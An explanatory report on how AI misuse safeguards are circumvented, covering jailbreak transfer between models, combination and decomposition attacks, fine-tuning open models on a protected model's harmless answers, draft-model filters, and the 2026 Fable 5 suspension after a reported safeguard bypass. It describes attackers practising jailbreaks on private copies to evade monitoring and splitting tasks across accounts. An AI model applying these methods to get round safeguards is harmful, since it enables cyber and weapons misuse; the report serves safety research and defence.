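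Chatbots sold to criminals are often ordinary models under another name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), from the security company Cato Networks, examines two chatbots advertised on a criminal forum as versions of "WormGPT". One was a wrapper around Grok that instructed it to ignore its safeguards, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Products like these make it easier for attackers to switch models, because the seller has already found a weakly protected one and the customer only has to pay for access.

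### How far the threat reports can be trusted

Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable apart from the copying campaign. Fable reached Amazon's cloud only in June 2026, near the end of the period Anthropic covered, so attackers had little time to misuse it. The hackers who used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus may have started before Fable was available. Fable's safeguards could also explain the finding, either by driving attackers to weaker models or by discouraging them altogether.

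A company can also see much more of what attackers do before it bans them than afterwards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It identified 13,873 separate actions but did not trace where the users went next. Anthropic usually learns where a banned user went only if that person comes back or another company gets in touch. It found one producer of fake political posts in Kenya because OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

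This blind spot hides both the attackers who move to an open-weight model on a private computer and those who give up. Anthropic also picked its cases for being notable and new, and they mostly involve governments, companies and organised criminals, who have the money and patience to try something else. The cases show that some attackers switch because of safeguards, and that an operator can be back within days of a ban. They can't show what share of all blocked attackers switch, which is the number that matters most for the weakest-link rule.

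### What happens when other crimes become harder

Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar problem, which they call displacement, such as burglars moving to the next street when one street gets better locks. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder. These contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target. Crime had moved in 26 percent of the observations, and in 27 percent it also fell where nobody had added protection. When crime moved to another area, the increase there was generally smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

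In 1980, after a change in traffic law, West German police began to fine people on the spot for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which made it riskier to steal a motorcycle without bringing one. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts fell by about two thirds over the next six years, while car thefts rose far less than motorcycle thefts fell. Many of the thieves had evidently wanted an easy way to get home and didn't switch to cars when motorcycles became harder to steal.

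People who misuse AI on impulse may behave the same way, but switching is easier for them. They can send the same request to any chatbot, whereas a motorcycle thief needs different skills to steal a car. A second refusal may still put some people off.

The closest parallel is probably the market for "booters", websites that knock other websites offline for a fee. Their customers also choose among many interchangeable services. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and Hutchings, 2019) compared five years of attack data with the dates of police action. When the police closed a single booter, attacks fell only briefly. In December 2018, the FBI closed several at once and made arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

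## Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on another

A jailbreak transfers best when the model the attacker practices on is similar to the target. The two may have the same weights but different deployers and safeguards. One may be a fine-tune of the other, its parent, which anyone can download. Or the two may be unrelated. The table shows how close a jailbreak already is to working on the target in each case, if the attacker found it on a copy of the practice model without filters or monitoring.

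| Relation between the models | What the jailbreak has already passed | What it still has to face |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The target's own trained refusals | Filters, account monitoring, identity checks and bans |
| Fine-tune and parent | The refusals that the fine-tune inherited | Any refusals that fine-tuning changed or added, then all the outer layers |
| Unrelated | Only another model's refusals | Every layer of the target |

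### The same weights behind different safeguards

Copies of a model with the same weights have the same trained refusals, so a jailbreak that gets past them on a private computer should also get past them at a host. Hosts often compress models to save memory, but this makes little difference. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that compressing eight models in two ways changed the success rate of its jailbreaks by at most six percentage points.

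The jailbreak must then get past the classifiers, and many jailbreaks don't. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much ability five Claude models lose under 28 jailbreaks, and notes that most of the 28 don't defeat the classifiers now in production. The same models would be much easier to misuse if somebody offered them without those classifiers.

Someone who has jailbroken an open-weight model on their own computer has little reason to attack a host that runs the same model, unless their computer is too slow. An attacker who wants to practise on a closed model before attacking one deployer has to go through another deployer that offers the same model. Anthropic applies the same real-time classifiers to its most capable models on all three large clouds, so a jailbreak that gets past them on one cloud has got past the classifiers that the other two use.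 The attacker can therefore practise on whichever cloud has the weakest account monitoring.

### A fine-tune and its parent

Many companies fine-tune a public open-weight model for their own product and keep the fine-tuned version private. Tan and colleagues tested whether someone who has only the public model can jailbreak the private one without sending it any trial requests. They took eight public models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters and made five fine-tuned versions of each, for general instructions, programming or mathematics. They used the public models to compute jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak as a success only if it worked on both the public model and the fine-tuned version.

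Jailbreaks found on a parent model with a standard method worked on its fine-tuned versions 9 to 40 percent of the time on average, depending on the parent. Tan and colleagues designed a method for this kind of transfer that reached 63 to 89 percent, which uses signals inside the parent to predict which jailbreaks will still work after fine-tuning. Jailbreaks usually worked best on fine-tuned versions of the parent they came from, but many pairings with a different parent's fine-tuned versions also had success rates above 60 percent.

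A company that fine-tunes a public model can therefore inherit weaknesses it has never tested for. Further safety training after fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only to between 54 and 76 percent. Tan and colleagues also tried six existing defences on four of the model families, and none brought the average below 47 percent for any family. In their own defence, the company secretly rearranges the public model's parameters before fine-tuning, without changing its answers, so the attacker practises on a model that differs internally from the company's. This cut the success rate to between 18 and 31 percent.

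All these models were small, and some date from 2023. None of the six defences was an AI classifier, the kind of filter large deployers rely on. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model's refusals inherit weak points from the model it was built on, but a fine-tuned model behind good filters could still be hard to misuse.

### Unrelated models since 2023

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to jailbreaks that transfer between unrelated models. They used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to compute short strings of apparent gibberish that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models too. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried this kind of attack on newer models.

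| Study | Target | Success with a plain request | Success with computed strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Luo and Han | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| Luo and Han | GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
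| Luo and Han | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of several strings worked, while Luo and Han allowed 15 attempts at each request, with or without a string. But the strings have clearly lost most of their effectiveness, and with Claude Sonnet 4 they worked slightly less often than making the request without one.

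Attacks hidden in images have transferred no better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed them on an open model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with no attack, they raised the success rate from 24 to 26 percent on GPT-5 and lowered it from 30 to 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between the open model and the targets.

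Jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer much better. Luo and Han also tested ready-made templates that disguise a harmful request as a different kind of task. The best of these worked for 98 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 60 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 attempts each. Luo and Han had switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the models easier to jailbreak.

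*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations that had fully jailbroken OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The number that drew a seriously harmful answer was:

- 36 with GPT-4o mini
- 28 with GPT-5
- 28 with Gemini 3 Flash
- 7 with Claude Opus 4.7
- 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Far fewer answers (between 2 and 11 per model) were detailed enough for a novice to follow. An AI model did all the grading, so the exact counts are uncertain. The GPT models might have been vulnerable because they share a developer with gpt-oss, but that can't explain Gemini's result. *JailBound* (2026) found a similar order with a much smaller practice model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The jailbreaks worked 33 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 17.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5.

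Jailbreaks also transfer better from models with strong refusals to models with weak ones than the reverse. In *ContextualJailbreak*, only 2 percent of the attacks found on a small Qwen model worked on gpt-oss-120b, while 70 percent of those found on gpt-oss-120b worked on the small model. An attacker who practises on a model that barely refuses anything learns little about how to jailbreak one with strong refusals. The most useful model to practise on is one that has strong refusals and that nobody is monitoring, such as an open-weight model from a careful developer.

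### What makes a jailbreak carry over

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside four small open models for an explanation of why jailbreaks transfer. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The refusal direction is the average activations for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

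Ball and colleagues computed 10,000 gibberish strings per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. The strings that transferred were mainly those that pushed the activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Requests that barely activated this direction without a string were the easiest to jailbreak. A new request's similarity to the one a string was computed for mattered much less. So a jailbreak can work on another model because it suppresses something that many models have in common.

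Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea of shared weaknesses on a larger scale, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

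From the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, they calculated two figures:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of the ten scores

If two answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the other eight score 0, the strength is 0.15 but the success is 0.9. The two figures often differ this much because jailbreaks work inconsistently. For nearly one input in five, the same model gave at least one answer scoring 0 and another scoring 1. A test that tries each jailbreak once will miss many that work on the second or third attempt.

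To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless requests and recorded the activations about four fifths of the way through each model. For every request, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it, its "neighbours". The similarity of the two models is

pairs of neighbours found in both models / pairs found in at least one

If every request has 60 neighbours on both models' lists, and each list has 40 that the other lacks, the similarity is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

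They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would work on another (the target), meaning that it scored at least 0.5 for success there. They measured prediction by the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction was better for more similar models. Strength was never a poor predictor for highly similar pairs, though it also worked well for some dissimilar ones. The relationship was strongest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

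A model similar to the target is good for practice because it helps an attacker find out which jailbreaks will transfer, even if most don't.

### Making a better practice model

Angell and colleagues also showed that an attacker can create this similarity. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse after training. The similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, whether they were the ready-made jailbreaks or new ones computed on the student.

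The imitated model never received a harmful request during training. If someone did this to a commercial model, a filter for dangerous questions would not flag any, though the volume of requests might attract attention. The 2023 results fit this pattern, since Zou and colleagues got their best average transfer from open models that had been trained on Claude's answers. Companies that train their own models on a rival's answers could unintentionally make attacks transfer better too. An open-weight model trained on Claude's answers, for example, might become more useful for developing attacks on Claude.

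However, this evidence comes from only three pairs of models, and the largest imitated model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading closed models probably have. Training a model on answers from another model in its family hardly changed how similar the two were. The target models' only protection was also their trained refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that stronger refusals can't solve the problem and recommend separate classifiers.

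### Practising where nobody is watching

Commercial deployers have defences that attackers can't practise against on their own computers. Developers patch widely shared jailbreaks, so when FAR.AI built the tests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, it expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well. It reworked the prompts because a patch is less likely to block the underlying trick than the exact wording. Some of these tricks worked on several models, while the success of others depended on the model and the field.

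Separate filters are a bigger obstacle. A classifier has its own weights and training, so it may not share the weaknesses of the model it protects. FAR.AI recommends independent filters on both requests and answers for this reason. The advantage shrinks if the deployer uses a public classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, because the attacker can download it too.

Some attacks also need feedback from the target model. The attacker sends a request, studies the response, adjusts the request and tries again, often many times. Practicing on another model can give the attacker a good starting point, but the last part of the search has to run through an account that the target's deployer can monitor and close.

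Even so, an attacker who practices on a private computer avoids most of the risk of being noticed. The search in *ContextualJailbreak* broke gpt-oss-120b on 40 percent of requests within ten attempts, but needed up to 100 attempts to reach 90 percent. A commercial service could easily notice dozens of failed jailbreaks from one account, whereas running them privately takes only time and electricity.

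The attacker can then bring a short list of promising jailbreaks to the real target. Suppose each has a 17.5 percent chance of working, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ContextualJailbreak*, and suppose the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of ten works is

1 − (1 − 0.175)¹⁰ ≈ 85%

Jailbreaks from one source tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. Monitoring can lower it further. If the deployer closes the account after three attempts, the probability falls to 44 percent, provided the attacker can't open another. A low transfer rate is therefore much more reassuring when the deployer limits the number of attempts.

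### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

Defenders can also use this transfer between models. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a tiny one, the deployer can run each request through the tiny model first and check its answers. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A "draft model" with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers that the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 checks these drafts, and if it finds four or more unsafe, the system refuses the request. Otherwise the request goes to the large model.

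The draft model doesn't have to be vulnerable to every jailbreak. Harmless requests almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts out of 20 are a useful warning. Being easy to jailbreak is an advantage in a draft model, and some small models that were harder to jailbreak were less useful as detectors.

Cai and colleagues tested the system with jailbreaks written for three open models released in 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They compared it with two ordinary uses of Llama Guard:

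- **Checking only the request.** The draft system missed 32 percent fewer jailbreaks on average. For computed strings of the 2023 type, the reduction was 57 percent. For a method that produces more natural text, which transferred less well to small models, it was under 8 percent.
- **Checking the large model's finished answer.** The draft system missed 17 percent fewer on average, but the results varied so widely that it must have done worse in some combinations. It was far faster, at 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per blocked request. Checking finished answers took over 334 seconds in the slowest case, because the large model had to write the whole answer first.

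All three approaches accepted about 98 percent of harmless requests. The requests were everyday writing, reasoning and general knowledge questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the system would refuse a virologist or a security researcher.

The draft system did best against the kind of attack that has lost most of its effectiveness against leading models. An attacker could also look for jailbreaks that work on the large model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different units, but they didn't test it. Both of their draft models are free to download, as is Llama Guard, so an attacker who knew which ones a deployer used could first test jailbreaks on a private copy of the whole filter.

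## Combining an unprotected model with a protected one

Combination attacks suit tasks in which only the easy parts are harmful. For example, people who apply for remote jobs under false identities need cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. Without jailbreaking either model, they can give that work to a capable protected model and the incriminating part to an open-weight model that is usually less capable but doesn't refuse requests.

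### Two models that fail alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this on models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A Claude 3 model did the ordinary programming and an open-weight model did the harmful part. The experiment covered 300 cases, made up of 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. Other experiments covered hacking scripts, explicit images, and messages meant to turn simulated social media users against a politician.

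Jones and colleagues also tested single models on each task, both with the whole task in one prompt and with the task split into parts that the same model completed. They included the split version because splitting a task might help a model even without a partner. The table shows the better of the two results for each model alone.

| Task | Open-weight model | Protected model | Open-weight model alone | Protected model alone | Together |
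|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a security flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a security flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Program with a security flaw | Llama 2 13B | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit image in an unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

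Claude 3 Opus failed on its own because it nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B failed because it couldn't write the programs. Jones and colleagues call a model "safe" for a task if it fails at the task by itself. By this definition Llama 2 70B was almost as safe as Claude 3 Opus, although the two together succeeded more than 40 percent of the time. The unprotected model does need some ability, since Llama 2 13B could do very little even with Claude's help.

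These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they had weaknesses at the time. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, and Claude 3 Opus had written the tasks, though Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. They also didn't try very hard to jailbreak the protected models, which might have worked better for some tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, that slightly later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks at all, so an attacker with access to one of those models wouldn't have needed a second.

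### Questions that are difficult and refused

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure the capability gain, meaning what a misused model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. They calculated it as

capability gain = success rate with the protected model's help − success rate of the unprotected model alone

A test of this combination is only informative if the questions are too hard for the unprotected model and harmful enough that the protected model refuses them. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite thousands of existing test questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and small open-weight models usually got it wrong. About 1 percent met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They made another 15 questions in cybersecurity.

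The simulated attacker used a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and could send the protected model 12 requests per question. Brown and colleagues gave four kinds of jailbreak the same budget. These are the results in biology:

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best combination attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
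| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Combination did much better than jailbreaks against GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. It did somewhat worse than jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. So if a developer makes jailbreaks harder, combination may become the attacker's best option. GPT-5's refusals still limited combination, since it answered only 48 percent of the harmless-looking questions it received.

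The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent overstates GPT-5's contribution. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so GPT-5 scored lower when asked directly than it would have by guessing among the four options. The small Qwen model scored between 28 and 33 percent when it did all the work itself, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points, or ten questions out of 50. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the protected models refused fewer questions when asked directly.

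Another control split up questions that the protected model was willing to answer. This lowered the score, so the gain in the main experiment came from answers that GPT-5 would not have given to the original question, rather than from more attempts or more time to think.

Brown and colleagues then tested how easy the attacks are to detect. They measured a filter by the probability that it gives a harmful request a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of a split task. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

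Stateful monitoring worked better. When a larger model judged each user's most suspicious requests together, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. This would still be hard to use in practice, because when the monitoring was set to catch 90 percent of attackers, more than four out of five users it flagged were innocent. It also relies on all the requests coming from one account, whereas *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers attackers who spread a task across identities that the service can't connect.

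### Training on harmless answers

The attackers in these experiments needed the protected model for every new task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who needs it only for training data. The attacker collects its harmless answers, trains an open-weight model on them, and then runs that model on a private computer. Closing the attacker's account at that point wouldn't take away the trained model.

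The test consisted of eight requests for help with making or handling chemical weapons, though one of them is really about a biological weapon. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about related but harmless chemistry and left out substances that would be useful for weapons. They trained four open-weight models, already stripped of their refusals, on the answers. Then they calculated how much of the distance to a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet each model had made up:

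share of gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (Claude's score − score before)

If an open-weight model scores 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and Claude scores 3, it has recovered 0.8 / 2, or 40 percent.

Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did best, recovering 38.8 percent of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest model, with 8 billion, recovered 24.7 percent. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the larger Llama on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1 percent. That figure still refers to the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how close Llama came to Claude 4 Opus.

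Perhaps any chemistry lessons would have done the same. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on several other materials to find out.

| Training material | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude's harmless answers on closely related chemistry | 38.8% (33.7% with a second set of questions) |
| Claude's answers on biology | 16.9% |
| Claude's answers on inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
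| The same textbooks as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| A jailbroken Claude's answers on other chemical weapons | 50.9% |

Training on textbooks didn't help, and reformatting them to match Claude's answers made no real difference. Open-weight models trained on their own answers improved little or got worse. Claude's answers on other subjects had much the same style as its chemistry answers but helped far less, so Llama was learning more than Claude's style. Kaunismaa and colleagues also kept the answers to similar lengths, because graders tend to prefer long ones.

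The textbook control is weaker than it looks. It used school and undergraduate textbooks, and specialist literature might work better. It also tested training a model on textbooks, which differs from a person consulting them while working. The experiment shows that Claude's answers are much better training material than introductory textbooks, but it doesn't show whether they are better than everything a determined chemist could find in a library.

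In the last row of the table, an attacker limited to harmless answers recovered 33.7 percent of the gap, compared with 50.9 percent with harmful ones. Refusals therefore removed about a third of the benefit.

Stricter filtering did not stop the attack. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a demonstration version of Claude whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92 percent of their original questions, which were harmless, so the filters would have blocked almost every honest chemist. But a different set of harmless questions got enough answers through for Llama to recover 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent using answers to the original kind of question from the same Claude model without classifiers.

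These results may not carry over to every field. In slides on their paper, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in biology, which they think may depend more on knowing facts.

### How much 40 percent of a gap is worth

The 40 percent figure measures how much of the gap in answer scores was recovered, not an attacker's chance of making a weapon. Another AI model scores the answers by comparing parts of each one with reference answers. On 120 pairs of answers, it agreed with human experts about which was better 88 percent of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have achieved 72 percent. But it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, and in this kind of chemistry a single wrong temperature or solvent can ruin the procedure.

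Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure has ten steps that must all succeed. If each step is 50 percent reliable, the procedure works about one time in a thousand, and raising each step to 60 percent increases that to only six in a thousand. If each step is 80 percent reliable, raising it to 90 percent increases the procedure's success rate from 11 percent to 35 percent. The same ten-point improvement can barely help one attacker and greatly help another, and the average score doesn't show which case applies.

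Llama's average improvement also includes tasks where it got worse. On one task, the share of its answers that gave a correct chemical route rose from zero to 11 percent after training, but on another it fell from 23 percent to zero. Most of the tasks where it improved least were about making the substance, which is presumably where an attacker needs the most help. Kaunismaa and colleagues accept that their retrained models do not yet match the leading ones. They worry that a leading model might one day be so far past a dangerous level of capability that an open-weight model could pass that level by recovering only part of the difference between them.

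All of these experiments graded only the text the models produced. None tested whether a person could carry out the instructions, and an attacker would still have to find the materials and learn the laboratory skills.

Real cases have been less dramatic so far. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who seemed to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one group used ChatGPT to help with software for sending fraudulent messages, and wanted to run that software on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Mostly, though, OpenAI saw people improving methods they already had.

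OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese models on its own computers. It used ChatGPT alongside those models, but only for office work that almost any model could have done, so ChatGPT probably added almost no capability.

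### What combination does to the weakest-link rule

The weakest-link rule counts only single deployments. Combination gives the attacker more options, because a pair of models has its own capability and its own price. The attacker's cost becomes

C(t) = the lowest cost among all deployments and combinations with capability of at least t

In the earlier invented example, Small costs $50 to break and has a capability of 40, Medium costs $5,000 and has 70, and Large costs $500,000 and has 95. Suppose $100 worth of harmless answers from Large raises Small's capability to 70. A task that needs 65 used to cost $5,000, because Medium was the cheapest model that could do it. Now it costs $150, although all three deployments are as hard to break as before. The group is less protected than the weakest-link rule predicts.

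Making Large harder to jailbreak doesn't prevent this, because nobody is jailbreaking it. Its deployer could refuse more of the harmless questions or find out who is asking them, but both would inconvenience honest customers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, and the fact that models can be combined is a good argument for that view. Large's safeguards still protect against the task that needs 90, which costs $500,000 as before.

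An attacker who combines the two models can do more as the protected one improves. Claude 3 Opus was usually more useful in such combinations than the smaller Claude 3 models, and training on answers from each new Anthropic or OpenAI release that Kaunismaa and colleagues tried worked better than training on answers from the last. This is a problem for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall them after release. When OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, it could not train it on answers from models that didn't exist yet. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that such tests should allow for future improvements in closed models.

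*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of answering model affects an attack. For each of 600 harmful aims, the same unprotected model wrote five harmless-looking questions and combined the answers, and only the model answering them changed. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give more useful help, according to a panel of four AI judges. Refusals made the help less useful. DeepSeek's model refused 11 percent of the questions outright and contributed less than some of the other models. GPT-5.2 more often refused only in part, and its partial answers were still useful to the attacker.

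Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let R be the probability that a model's answers to k questions add up to something forbidden, and R* the same probability if the answers followed the patterns in the training data perfectly. If Δ measures how far the model's answers depart from those patterns, then

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

With five questions and a Δ of 0.02, R lies within 0.22 of R*. Larger models have a smaller Δ, which brings R closer to R*. This makes them more dangerous only if R* is higher than R was before. The formula also sets no useful limit once the right-hand side reaches 1, which happens at a Δ of 0.4 with five questions. Δ adds up over every word of an answer, so long answers from real models may well exceed 0.4. The comparison between models is better evidence than the theorem, though it relies on AI judges and can't measure how often people attempt such attacks.

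A stronger unprotected model can make the combination more capable while gaining less from the protected model. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with much larger open-weight models in place of the small Qwen. With GPT-5's help, these models answered between 71 and 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about half for the small one. But GPT-5 raised the score of Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, only from 68 to 78 percent, and Qwen 3, with 235 billion, scored 73 percent with or without help. An attacker who has Qwen 3 can use it alone, so GPT-5's safeguards make no difference to these questions.

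## Judging a safeguard by what other models already offer

If attackers can get the same help from another model, a company may conclude that its own safeguard matters less. Anthropic relied on this argument in June 2026, when the US government forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which helps companies find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

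Amazon, which offers Claude on its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, ran its own tests. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review all of it for security problems. Fable refused, but it agreed to fix the code. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the fixes, which they did in several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

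On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass. Jassy also stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

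Anthropic kept both models online. Shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said on the day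 of the order that the letter gave no specific details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

Anthropic's main defence was that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find them. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit.

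This did not end the suspension. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of "diversion risks". Fable returned on 1 July.

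When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the classifier adds almost no protection against misuse of those flaws. The classifier could still be useful if the same wording would have led Fable to reveal flaws that weaker models miss.

### Two different comparisons

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Both were comparing everything the model behind Fable's safeguards could do with what other models could do. Anthropic was comparing only what Amazon had got out of the model with what others could do. Both sides could be right, since even a very dangerous model can have a minor bypass.

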